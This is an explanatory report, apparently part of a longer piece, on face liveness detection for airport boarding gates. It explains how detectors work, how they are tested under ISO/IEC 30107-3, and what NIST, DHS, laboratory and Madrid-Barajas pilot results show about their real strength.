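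Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reported in October that a product from Idemia Public Security had blocked every attack in an evaluation by BixeLab, a testing laboratory, and that few vendors had so far confirmed their compliance with a standard in this way. Vendors normally commission and pay for such evaluations, so this one is best read as vendor-commissioned. The result may still be correct, but the vendor chooses which product to submit and has little reason to publicise a failure.

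How much a perfect blocking score shows also depends on how many attacks the laboratory tried. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 attempts, it could be nearly 10%. A laboratory can only try the tools it has, and its results may not hold for others, since detectors that caught every morph made with familiar software did badly on morphs made with other software. A perfect blocking score also does not show how many genuine applicants the product turned away.

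## How liveness detection works

A liveness detector has to measure slight flaws in colour and sharpness that a face matcher ignores, since they may be the only difference between a photograph and a live face. Standards call this task presentation attack detection. *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to use one neural network for both face recognition and liveness detection. The results were disappointing when both tasks used the same features, so the developers took the liveness decision from the network's middle layers, which keep more local detail, and used the final layer for recognition.

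Passive methods analyse camera images while the passenger does nothing special. Active methods ask the passenger for a response, or change the light on the face and measure what happens. Both can work with an ordinary colour camera alone or with extra sensors. In *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*, Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2023) note that special hardware tends to detect attacks well but is expensive and uncommon. Most research therefore concerns software for cameras that operators already have.

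### What gives a copy away

A printed photo of a face differs in texture from a real face because of the paper, the printing dots and the detail lost when a photograph is photographed again. The local binary pattern, an older measure of texture, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, writing 1 for a neighbour at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. The eight digits form a binary number from 0 to 255, and skin and paper tend to produce these numbers in different proportions. Screens leave a more regular trace, caused by interference between the screen's pixel grid and the camera's. A Fourier transform, which splits an image into repeating patterns of different spacing, can show this interference as isolated peaks.

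Texture methods can catch prints, screens and some masks, but they need sharp, well-lit pictures. Many detectors also shrink the face image to 224 pixels across. If the face is 15 centimetres wide, each pixel then covers about 0.7 millimetres, which is far too coarse to show the individual pixels of a phone screen. The detector then depends on whatever interference pattern survives the shrinking, and a good mask doesn't produce one because it has no pixel grid.

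Depth is harder to fake with a flat object. Two cameras side by side see each point of the face in slightly different positions, and the shift *d* between them depends on the distance *Z*:

$$d=\frac{fB}{Z}$$

Here *B* is the gap between the cameras and *f* is their focal length in pixels. With a gap of 5 centimetres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cheek half a metre away shifts by 100 pixels and a nose tip 2.5 centimetres nearer shifts by 105. At one metre the difference falls from about five pixels to 1.3, so depth is much harder to measure when the passenger stands further back. Other sensors project infrared dots or time the return of a light pulse. All of these methods can expose prints and screens, and even a bent print lacks the shape of a nose. They tend to miss rigid masks, which are shaped like a face. Marcel's lecture slides, *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2025), cite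 a 2017 demonstration in which a specially made mask unlocked an iPhone X, whose Face ID measures depth.

Infrared cameras help because materials that look alike in visible light can look different in infrared. According to Marcel, prints made with non-metallic inks should be barely visible in the near infrared, and wavelengths of 850 to 950 nanometres should separate skin from other materials better. Most phone screens emit very little near-infrared light, so a replayed face appears dark. Masks are harder to detect because some mask materials reflect near-infrared light much as skin does. Longer wavelengths, around 1,450 nanometres, separate masks from skin well because the water in skin absorbs them strongly. Marcel reports that even a low-resolution sensor for this range greatly improves detection, but such sensors are rarer than near-infrared ones.

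A thermal camera can detect simple printed photos and masks by measuring the average temperature of parts of the face. Make-up barely changes that average, so detecting it would take a more precise temperature map. Thin masks are also harder to detect because they warm up on the wearer's face.

Motion methods check for blinking, changes of expression, or a head that moves independently of its background. If someone holds up a photograph that includes background, the face and background move together. A photograph on a stand may not move at all. These methods work against ordinary prints, but a video contains blinks and expressions, and someone wearing a paper mask with eye holes can blink normally.

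Pulse detection can expose masks that fool depth sensors. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin, which slightly changes the skin's colour. The change is too small to measure in one pixel, so software averages many. If random noise shifts each pixel by about two brightness steps, averaging 10,000 pixels reduces the noise to 0.02 steps, which may be small enough to reveal the pulse. The software then looks for a regular rhythm at a plausible heart rate. A mask blocks this signal by covering the skin. Make-up and small attachments may leave enough skin exposed to show the attacker's pulse, and a good video could reproduce the colour changes of the person filmed.

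An active check might require the passenger to turn their head, follow a moving point with their eyes or say some words. An ordinary photograph can't do any of this, and a recorded video probably won't match the instructions. But someone in a well-fitting mask can follow most of them. A system can also flash coloured light and check that the reflection changes at the right moment and in the right places. This helps against screens, which emit light of their own, but a solid mask reflects the flashes too.

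None of these methods stops an identical twin or the holder of a morphed passport.

### From face crop to score to threshold

Passive detectors based on neural networks usually learn which visual cues to combine. The software first finds the face, straightens it and crops the image around it. A tight crop removes clues such as hands, paper edges and the frame of a phone, while a wide one includes background that may mislead the network. The crop is then resized, typically to 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each.

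A vision transformer, the type of network in many recent detectors, divides the picture into small squares. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels there are 196 of them. Successive layers combine information within and between squares until the whole picture becomes a list of features, *h*. The last layer gives each feature a weight, adds them up and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

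The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled pictures of real faces and attacks. If the total is 2, the score is 0.88. A gate with a threshold of 0.80 would accept the face as genuine, but one with a threshold of 0.90 would treat it as an attack.

A liveness score of 0.88 doesn't mean an 88% chance that the passenger is genuine, because the score reflects the mix of attacks and genuine faces in the training data. In one common training set, about three-quarters of the examples are attacks, whereas almost nobody in a boarding queue is attacking the gate. The developer has to set the threshold on pictures that weren't used in training, and the threshold works as intended only if pictures taken at the gate produce similar scores.

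A detector can also average its scores across several frames. This reduces random errors but not errors that the detector repeats in every frame, such as mistaking a reflection on someone's glasses for a screen.

### Combining the detector with the matcher

The simplest arrangement is sequential. The detector checks each face first, and only faces that pass go to the matcher. If the detector wrongly stops 1% of genuine passengers and the matcher fails to recognise 1% of the rest, about 2% have to see staff. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues point out that this order reduces the matcher's workload but adds the two processing times together, which makes it slower than running both at once.

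When liveness detection and face matching run at once, the system can also combine their scores and apply a single threshold. Suppose it requires an average of at least 0.60. A passenger in awkward light with a liveness score of 0.45 and a match score of 0.90 averages 0.675 and passes, though a sequential system requiring 0.50 for liveness would have stopped them. But a photograph scoring 0.30 for liveness and 0.95 for the match also passes, with an average of 0.625, because a good photograph's high match score can make up for its low liveness score. Developers can reduce this risk by including attacks when they choose the weights, or by also requiring a minimum liveness score.

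Marcel reports that four matchers alone accepted 88.5% to 95% of attacks. Joint scoring, which combined each matcher's score with those of liveness detectors, cut this to between 2.6% and 5.7%. The method dates from 2014, so these figures are better evidence of the gain from joint scoring than of a current gate's security. They also depend on how much weight the operator gives to stopping attacks relative to stopping ordinary strangers, since one threshold has to do both.

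Systems can combine several detectors because no single method works best against every attack. Suppose a depth detector and an infrared detector each miss 10% of masks of a certain kind and flag 1% of genuine passengers. If their errors are independent and a passenger must pass both, only 1% of those masks get through, but about 2% of genuine passengers trigger an alarm. Two detectors that rely on the same texture will often miss the same mask, so a second sensor is more likely to add new information than a second network processing the same image.

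### Unfamiliar cameras and attacks

Developers usually train and test a detector on laboratory datasets, in which a few cameras record a few kinds of attack. If the fake faces in one dataset come from a particular tablet, the network may learn to recognise the tablet. Such a detector can do almost perfectly on other pictures from the same dataset but fail at an airport with different lighting and cameras. Even if genuine faces still score higher than attacks there, all the scores may have shifted, so the original threshold may no longer separate the two.

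Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection*, measured this loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data using four datasets of prints and screen replays. They trained 30 image networks on each dataset in turn and tested them on all four. Their error rate is the average of the share of attacks missed and the share of genuine faces flagged, so random guessing would score 50%. The two networks that transferred best had an average error of 0.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 19.8% on the others.

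More varied training data didn't reliably help. One of the two leading networks had an average error of 3.5% across the four test sets after training on Replay-Attack, a dataset recorded with a fixed display set-up, but 21.4% after training on OULU-NPU, which uses six different phone cameras. Larger networks weren't reliably better either once the researchers had adapted them to the task.

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, might transfer better because their general training covers far more than laboratory spoofs. They can also describe the evidence for a decision. In *FAS-R1*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one to identify an attack, mark its location and explain its answer. Its average error was 1.2% on familiar data and 5.3% to 6.4% when they trained it on two datasets and tested it on a third. The 1.2% figure may be too low, because the researchers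 split the data by image, so similar frames of one person could have ended up in both training and testing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intuition to Investigation*, gave their model tools to use before answering, including a zoom, local binary patterns and the Fourier transform. They trained it on one large dataset and tested it on eleven others. The average error was 7.5%, compared with 11.3% for the best earlier method tested. With only the zoom, it was 10.6%, so the older texture and edge measurements also helped. Error ranged from zero on one dataset to 18.0% on HiFiMask, a collection of highly realistic masks.

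| Detector | Average error, familiar data | Average error, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPixBiS, an older neural detector (tested by Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues) | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| Best-transferring adapted image networks (Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues) | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| Vision-language model trained on OULU-NPU (Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues) | 3.2% | 8.3–26.6% |
| ResNet, an older image network (tested by Wang and colleagues) | 2.3% | 29.8–50.0% |
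| FAS-R1 (Wang and colleagues) | 1.2% | 5.3–6.4% |
| Vision-language model with tools (Zhang and colleagues) | – | 7.5% on average, 0–18.0% by dataset |

The rows come from different tests, so 6% in one isn't necessarily better than 8% in another. Within Wang and colleagues' test, though, the improvement over ResNet is large. Even so, if a detector with an average error of 5.5% made both types of error at that rate, it would miss one attack in 18 and flag about 23 honest passengers on a flight of 420. These tests also withhold whole datasets from training rather than whole types of attack. A detector trained on prints from one laboratory may recognise prints from another, but that is little evidence that it would detect an object unlike anything in its training.

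General-purpose models can do well without special training, but not consistently. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues asked 16 openly available models to score each picture, and the best had an average error of 31.1%. In Wang and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had error rates of around 30%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 6.8%. Gemini had no training for the task, so the fairest comparison is with the specialised model on unfamiliar data, where the gap is small.

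Accurate explanations from a model could help staff resolve an alarm. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues did not check their models' explanations for invented details. Wang and colleagues did assess explanations, though they used other language models to do it.

### One detector for physical and digital attacks

Some developers train a single detector to catch both objects held in front of the camera and digitally altered faces. Such a detector would suit enrolment by phone, where an applicant might hold up a print or inject a deepfake. But the two kinds of attack leave different traces. A print may have the wrong texture all over, while a face swap may look wrong only where the new face meets the original head. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* that training on both at once can pull a network in conflicting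 directions and blur the cues it needs to detect each.

The method separates the two parts of the training. Its average error was 28.1% on part of a dataset with 14 kinds of physical attack and 40 kinds of digital attack, even though the training and test pictures came from the same collection. The best competing method had a higher average error, 29.6%, but did better on the other three reported measures, including overall accuracy. Separating the training may help, but this result is weak evidence that it does.

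*DINO-VPT* (2026) uses a harder test of generalisation, training a detector on digital attacks and testing it on physical ones, then doing the reverse. A boarding gate's camera faces physical objects, so a detector specialised for physical attacks, with separate protection for the data link, may be safer for an airport than one network that handles both.

### Attacks on the detector itself

A liveness detector is usually a neural network, so an attacker can compute patterns to fool it, just as they can with a matcher. The printed face pieces described earlier, which Yang and colleagues tested, usually got past commercial liveness services, though their realistic shape may have helped as much as the computed colouring.

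An attacker at a gate has to get one object past both the face matcher and the liveness detector, which is harder than fooling one of them in a laboratory. But many new detectors are built from the same few public image networks, so an attacker could usefully practise on one of those instead. A detector can have a low error rate on ordinary prints and masks and still have this weakness.

### What suits a boarding gate

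Boarding leaves too little time for several methods that work well elsewhere. A prompt that takes three seconds per passenger adds 21 minutes to the boarding of 420 people through one gate, or more than ten minutes through two gates in parallel. Pulse detection is also too slow, because it needs several heartbeats to find a reliable rhythm, and one second of video contains only about one at 70 beats a minute.

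Passengers also walk, talk and look at their phones, and this movement blurs texture and changes the light on the face, which can hide the much smaller changes caused by the pulse. A window behind the queue can leave faces dark, and sunlight contains enough infrared to interfere with some sensors. Hats cover or shade the forehead, one of the better places to measure a pulse. Glasses can hide a blink or reflect a bright light, and ordinary glass blocks the wavelengths that thermal cameras use.

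| Method | Extra hardware | Demand on the passenger | Main difficulty at boarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture and screen patterns | None | None | Blur, distance and poor light |
| Depth | Second camera or depth sensor | Stand within range | Less precise further away |
| Near infrared | Infrared camera and lamp | Face the camera | Sunlight and reflections from glasses |
| Motion | None | A short wait | Walking makes natural movement hard to interpret |
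| Pulse | Usually none | Several seconds of stillness | Time, movement and covered skin |
| Prompts | Usually none | Follow instructions | Time, language and disability |
| Changing light | Controllable lamp or screen | Brief stillness | Bright surroundings |

The most practical combination is a passive detector, which can work on the pictures the gate already takes, with depth and near-infrared sensors where the operator can afford them. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues measured passive detection times of about 2 milliseconds per picture for an image network and 515 milliseconds for a vision-language model, both on a powerful data-centre processor. Half a second would be noticeable at a gate that now takes about one second, and a model that calls several tools in turn could take longer. The researchers recommend image networks for automated gates and suggest vision-language models where someone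 needs a written reason, as in border decisions or document checks.

### The Madrid-Barajas pilot

Published tests of liveness detection inside an airport are rare. *Face Recognition-based Presentation Attack Detection in a Two-step Segregated Automated Border Control* (Ortega del Campo, Conde and colleagues, 2017) describes one conducted in December 2016 in the arrivals area of a satellite terminal at Madrid-Barajas. The test concerned border control, not boarding, and used equipment from ABC4EU, a European project to develop border gates for travellers from outside the Schengen area.

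At a kiosk, the system compared a live picture of the traveller with the photograph on their passport's chip. A separate gate then took another picture and compared it with the one from the kiosk. Attackers used the genuine passports of nine people and tried to pass as them with six kinds of object: a printed photograph, a paper mask with the eyes cut out, a video on a screen, a resin mask, a T-shirt and a printed morph.

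The table gives each attack's equal error rate, the measure used earlier for morph detectors.

| Attack | Attempts at kiosk | Error at kiosk | Attempts at gate | Error at gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 9 | 20.0% | 4 | 20.7% |
| Paper mask | 9 | 3.3% | 5 | 20.7% |
| Video on a screen | 5 | 15.1% | 6 | 17.1% |
| Resin mask | 6 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| Printed morph | 8 | 0% | 7 | 50.0% |
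| T-shirt | 7 | 25.8% | 2 | 0% |
| All attacks | 44 | 12.1% | 30 | 21.1% |

These are tiny samples, because the researchers were working at a real border crossing and could bring in only a few people. Six resin masks without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Two T-shirts prove almost nothing. (The counts are also slightly off: the published error rates fit 46 attacks at the kiosk and 29 at the gate.)

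Error rates depended heavily on the threshold. At the kiosk, a threshold of 80 out of 100 missed 17% of attacks and flagged 7% of genuine presentations, while a threshold of 90 missed 11% and flagged 73%. At the gate, a threshold of 80 missed 59% of attacks and flagged no genuine travellers, while a threshold of 95 missed 21% and flagged 14%. A threshold that suited one device therefore suited the other poorly, even though both were part of the same system in the same terminal.

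Ortega del Campo and colleagues attribute the kiosk's better results to the age of the passport photographs. They had made the masks and prints from pictures taken a few days before, which resembled the new kiosk picture more than the older passport one. This suggests that the software's score depended partly on resemblance to the reference photo, not only on signs of life. The resin masks may have failed because they were poor likenesses. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who copied the passport photograph itself might have done better at the kiosk, and they recommend that the gate compare the traveller with both earlier pictures.

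The researchers had not yet switched on liveness control in the live system, so the pilot doesn't show how many attackers it would have stopped or how it would have affected ordinary travellers. They favoured strict settings because a border officer supervised the gates and could check anyone the software flagged. At a boarding gate, airline staff would usually do those checks.

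## How resistance to attack is tested

The Madrid researchers reported their errors separately for each kind of attack, as the international standard for testing liveness detectors, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023), requires. The standard describes how to run a test and report the results, and it classifies known types of attack. It has no pass mark, so laboratories and buyers set their own. It covers only attacks at the camera, not the security of the whole system, so a detector can score perfectly while the gate remains vulnerable to morphs and injected video.

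### Error rates for each type of attack

A tester groups attacks into types, such as printed photographs or silicone masks, and makes a number of attempts with each. For attempt *i*, let $R_i$ be 1 if the detector calls it an attack and 0 if it calls it genuine. With $N_k$ attempts of type *k* and $N_g$ presentations by genuine users, the detector's two error rates are

$$\text{APCER}_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}(1-R_i),\qquad \text{BPCER}=\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i=1}^{N_g}R_i$$

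APCER is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and BPCER is its false-alarm rate. For each type of attack, testers also report IAPAR, which measures the detector and matcher together.

*A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (2019) defines this measure, under its older name IAPMR, for one-to-one systems. A tester at a gallery gate would have to decide whether to count only matches with the intended traveller or to count any match, as for a stowaway. Evasion has its own measures. A glossary on nlfnorm.cz, a Czech site about product rules, lists one called the concealer attack presentation non-identification rate.

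Many studies, including most of those behind the liveness figures in the previous section, report the average of APCER and BPCER. A detector that misses 20% of masks and flags no honest passengers averages 10%. A detector that misses 10% of masks and flags 10% of honest passengers has the same average, but only this one would delay honest passengers at the gate.

Sometimes the software gives no answer, perhaps because it can't find a face. The attack presentation non-response rate (APNRR) and the bona fide presentation non-response rate (BPNRR) are the shares of attacks and of genuine presentations that end this way. Testers usually treat a missing answer as suspicious, so it counts as a caught attack if the presentation was an attack and as a false alarm if it was genuine. This suits a boarding gate, where the attacker or passenger would go to a member of staff in either case.

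The 2023 edition also made a combined measure mandatory. ID R&D, a company that sells liveness detectors, explains that it adds the false rejection rate (FRR) to the share of accepted attacks:

$$\text{RIAPAR}=\text{IAPAR}+\text{FRR}$$

A system that accepts 3% of mask attempts and refuses 2% of genuine users scores 5%, the sum of the two error rates. If the developer makes it so strict that it accepts no masks but refuses 30% of genuine users, it scores 30%, so developers can't get a good score by refusing almost everyone. But the sum gives both errors the same weight per percentage point, and attackers and passengers don't arrive at a gate in equal numbers. If one person in 100,000 is an attacker, then among ten million people an extra point of IAPAR means one more successful attack, while an extra point of false rejections means about 100,000 more refused passengers.

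### NIST's test of 82 detectors

The largest public comparison is *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, NIST IR 8491). Between January and February 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 algorithms. NIST ran them on about 20,000 pictures and videos of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. It kept these files on its own computers so that developers couldn't train on them. All the algorithms were designed to detect impersonation, and 27 were also designed to detect evasion.

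The attacks fell into nine types, all publicly documented. NIST has named only three: photographs on paper or a screen, flexible silicone masks covering the whole head, and ordinary protective face masks. It named a type only if several developers could detect it well, so the six unnamed types include those that are hard to detect. A picture accompanying NIST's public summary, *What's Wrong With This Picture?*, shows heavy make-up as an example of an attack, so make-up may be one of the unnamed types.

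NIST reported each algorithm's missed attacks at a setting that limits false alarms to 1%, and its false alarms at a setting that limits missed attacks to 1%. NIST gives automated gates as an example of where the first setting makes sense, because nearly everyone who uses them is honest. The median column is calculated from NIST's full results.

| Impersonation attack | Attack pictures | Missed by the best algorithm, at 1% false alarms | Missed by the median algorithm, at 1% false alarms | Fewest false alarms, at 1% missed |
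|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Photograph or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 41% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 82% | 0.03% |
| Type 7 (unnamed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 89% | 1.2% |
| Type 1 (unnamed) | 1,119 | 7% | 90% | 6.9% |
| Type 4 (unnamed) | 619 | 13% | 92% | 20% |

A good detector can stop almost all photographs. Fourteen of the 82 algorithms tested missed 1% or fewer. But the median algorithm did far worse than the best, so knowing only that a gate has liveness detection gives little idea of how well it would resist even a photograph.

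The medians somewhat exaggerate the weakness, because some algorithms that could detect attacks were recorded as missing all of them. One of iProov's algorithms failed to process 1.6% of genuine pictures. Each failure counted as a false alarm, so no threshold could bring its false alarm rate down to 1%, and NIST's tables show it missing every attack at that setting. At the other setting, it had the best result on Type 1. Other algorithms probably gave many genuine pictures the same score, so no threshold produced exactly the required share of false alarms. Without the fifteen algorithms recorded as missing 100% of photograph attacks, the median falls from 40% to 15%.

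Results on the zoomed pictures show that some detectors rely on seeing the attacker's hands and the edge of the paper or tablet, which were visible in the ordinary photograph attacks but not in the zoomed versions. An algorithm from the Spanish company Alice Biometrics missed none of the ordinary pictures but 22% of the zoomed ones, and one from the Taiwanese company CyberLink missed 1.6% and 60%. A gate that crops its pictures tightly around the face before running the detector could have the same problem.

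### How an average hides the worst attack

The next table shows the results for four of the leading algorithms at the 1% false-alarm setting, and the result when NIST added their scores. The bottom row pools all the impersonation pictures, contrary to the standard.

| Share of attacks missed | CyberLink | ID R&D | Kakao Brain | STCON | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 1.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0% |
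| Photograph or screen, zoomed in | 60% | 0.5% | 3.1% | 6% | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 1% | 2% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 6% | 72% | 0.6% |
| Type 1 | 18% | 10% | 7% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Type 4 | 13% | 42% | 66% | 19% | 10% |
| All pictures pooled | 13% | 25% | 10% | 39% | 1% |

Kakao Brain's algorithm has the best pooled figure of the four, but an attacker with a silicone mask would get past it about half the time. ID R&D's pooled figure is much worse, mainly because nearly half the pictures are Type 7. Yet its result on its worst attack type, 42%, is lower than the worst result of any other algorithm in the test. Pooled figures depend on how many pictures of each type the tester collected, but an attacker can choose the type that works. The result for the worst type is therefore more useful for judging security, provided that an attacker could plausibly carry out that attack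 at a gate.

Combining the algorithms works well because they have different weaknesses. STCON's algorithm missed 72% of Type 7 pictures and CyberLink's missed only 1.2%, so adding the scores together usually revealed the attack. The combination still missed 10% of Type 4 pictures, which its 1% miss rate across all the pictures doesn't show. NIST chose the four algorithms after seeing their results on these same pictures, so the combination would probably do a little worse on new ones.

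Using all four of these algorithms together would also be slow. Each took between 2.0 and 3.7 seconds to judge one picture on a server. Running them one after another would take about 11 seconds, and running them in parallel would take 3.7 seconds, as long as the slowest. A gate that now answers in one second would need faster versions.

### Evasion and video

Evasion was harder to detect than impersonation. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best algorithms missed none of the protective face masks, 0.9% of photographs, 5% of silicone masks and 62% of Type 4 attacks. Several of the attack pictures had also been used in the impersonation test. CyberLink's algorithm missed 1% of the silicone masks when NIST called its impersonation function, but 60% when NIST called its evasion function. An operator who switched on the wrong function could therefore lose most of the protection.

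Combining four evasion detectors improved detection of most types of attack. However, the combination missed 15% of zoomed photographs, while two of its detectors, from Onfido and Kakao Brain, missed only 7% and 12% on their own. The combination adds the detectors' scores, so a poor detector counts as much as a good one.

Ngan and colleagues also compared 747 videos with still pictures from the same sessions. In the impersonation test, another STCON algorithm missed 9% of attacks in stills and 3% in videos, while Kakao Brain's missed 1% in stills and 4% in videos. These differences are small for a set of 79 attack videos, where each video accounts for more than a percentage point. The typical video lasted 25 seconds, but a boarding gate has time for only a second or two, so it may gain much less from video than these results suggest.

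False-alarm rates differed by race and sex, but the pattern varied between algorithms, and no group was consistently worse off.

NIST tested only software that analyses ordinary colour pictures. It excluded depth and infrared sensors, instructions to the passenger, controlled lighting and injected video. The people in the pictures faced a fixed camera with neutral expressions. The test did not include face matching, so the results show how often the software missed an attack (APCER), not how often an impostor would be accepted by a full system (IAPAR). A gate with a depth sensor could do much better against photographs, and a badly lit gate could do worse against all types of attack.

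The results are also more than three years old, and NIST has apparently not published a second round. A newer academic competition, LivDet-Face 2026, took place at a biometrics conference in Rome. Incode, an identity-checking company, says it won the video category.

### What zero misses can prove

STCON's algorithm missed none of the 207 silicone-mask pictures, and NIST prints its error rate as "0 ± 0". The margin shows how much the error rate varies across samples drawn at random from the test pictures. If the test set contains no errors, no sample can contain one, so the margin is zero however small the set, even though the true rate isn't known exactly.

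A better way is to ask how high the true miss rate *p* could be before a run of *n* catches in a row became implausible. At the usual 95% confidence level, the limit is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

An algorithm that caught all 207 pictures could still have a true miss rate of up to 1.4%. Four algorithms caught all 1,417 photographs, which lowers the limit to 0.2% for each. The test had only ten videos of silicone masks, so an algorithm that caught all ten could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%.

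Those limits assume that every picture is an independent trial. Several pictures of one mask under the same lights are closer to one trial repeated, and NIST doesn't give the number of separate masks. If there were ten, and a detector always caught or always missed a given mask, then 207 pictures would be worth no more than ten, and the limit would return to 26%. The correct limit is probably somewhere between that and the one for 207 independent trials. Testing more masks would help much more than taking more pictures of the same ones.

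Picking the best of 82 algorithms also favours the lucky ones. An algorithm with a true miss rate of 1% has about one chance in eight of catching all 207 pictures, so if ten such algorithms were tested, at least one would probably catch them all.

### Laboratory certificates

Vendors advertise a certificate more often than a place in NIST's tables. Laboratories test at numbered levels of difficulty, and DHS similarly sorts attacks into three classes. According to Facephi, a Spanish vendor, class A covers paper prints and pictures on a screen, class B covers paper masks and video playback, and class C covers sophisticated attacks that need special equipment and a lot of money. According to Biometric Update's *presentation attack detection* page, iBeta, an American laboratory, has added a Level 3 to its tests and awarded a first pass.

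Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab* describes a recent certification test of 100 attacks, which used four types of object made to imitate five people. The laboratory also ran 50 genuine transactions with ten people. The detector made no errors.

By the formula above, the true miss rate could be as high as 3% even though there were no misses in 100 attempts. If the laboratory divided the attempts evenly, each type had 25, and the miss rate for any one type could be as high as 11%. There were no false alarms in 50 transactions, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 5.8%, or about 24 passengers on a flight of 420. These limits are again too low, because only five people were imitated and only ten took part as themselves. The certificate is good evidence that the product isn't easy to beat with these four objects, but it doesn't show whether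 the detector stops 99.9% of them or 95%.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its passwordless sign-in standards, runs a biometric certification scheme that covers ordinary errors as well as resistance to spoofing. Its laboratories measure whether an impostor gets through the complete component, which is closer to what an airport needs to know than a detector's error rates alone.

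Both kinds of certificate usually cover phones or products for phones. A vendor may install the same detector at a gate with a different camera, a longer distance to the face and a looser threshold, but the certificate does not cover that combination. An airport could ask the laboratory to repeat the attacks on the gate hardware, at the threshold the airport plans to use.

### The DHS trials

DHS has run two rounds of independent trials at its Maryland Test Facility, both on systems that let people prove their identity with a phone. The 2024 round, called the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, tested six active detectors and 15 passive ones. It involved 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system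 missed 2% of printed and on-screen images, but the worst missed 88%.

The active systems were better at stopping attacks than at admitting real users. DHS wanted a false alarm rate below 3%, but Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports rates from 3.5% to 58.6% for the active systems. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the same target. Each active system was tested on two phone platforms, making 12 combinations. Ten of these met the security target for class A attacks, and six met it for classes B and C.

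In the latest round, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems against new thresholds. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of the active systems met the minimum for catching attacks. Eight of the passive systems met the minimum for false alarms, but only one met the minimum for catching attacks.

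| System in the 2025 round | Kind | Attacks missed | False alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (PAD-P 9) | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security (PAD-A 5) | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| PAD-A 2 | Active | 0% | About 6% | – |

DHS doesn't name the vendors, but those with good results tend to identify themselves publicly. PAD-A 2 probably belongs to Identy.io, which announced in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) that its system was the only one to let no attack through. Paravision's result is the most relevant to boarding, because a passenger could walk up and look at the camera as usual. However, its time of 2.3 seconds covers only processing, and 23 seconds per passenger is far too long at a gate.

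The 2024 and 2025 rounds don't show whether the industry improved, because DHS relaxed its thresholds between them. Idemia met every threshold in 2025 while missing 3.3% of attacks, which would have failed the 2024 target of below 3%. DHS also raised the limit on false alarms for active systems to 5%.

A system that stops the most expensive attacks may still miss simpler ones, so a buyer can't assume that a pass at the top level covers the levels below it. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the American company Aware's passive system stopped every attack in class C, the top level. But only one passive system met the overall security threshold, and it wasn't Aware's, so Aware's system must have missed too many of the simpler attacks.

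### How the setting changes the result

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology test runs software on stored pictures, as NIST did. A scenario test uses volunteers and simulates the conditions of use, and an operational test takes place where people really use the system. Tests closer to real use cost more and are harder to repeat.

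A scenario test run for DHS in September 2024 shows that a technology test can miss the effects of lighting and staff help. Testers photographed 634 volunteers on three models of phone and gave the pictures to nine commercial passive detectors, which the vendors had set to flag 1% of genuine users as attacks. In office light with staff helping, seven of the nine detectors flagged less than 3% of genuine users on every phone. Four stayed below 3% when volunteers followed on-screen instructions by themselves, and only one did in very dim light.

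One detector raised no false alarms in office light. In dim light, at 20 lux or less, it wrongly flagged 66% of volunteers on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on the combination of detector, camera and lighting. Boarding gates are rarely that dark, so the self-service result is more relevant to them. The self-service setting had no staff and warmer light than the office setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the absence of staff.

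Howard and colleagues tested only honest volunteers, with no attacks. Their results therefore can't show whether a detector that flags more genuine faces as attacks in poor light also catches more real attacks or just flags faces at random.

### Testing a gate as a whole

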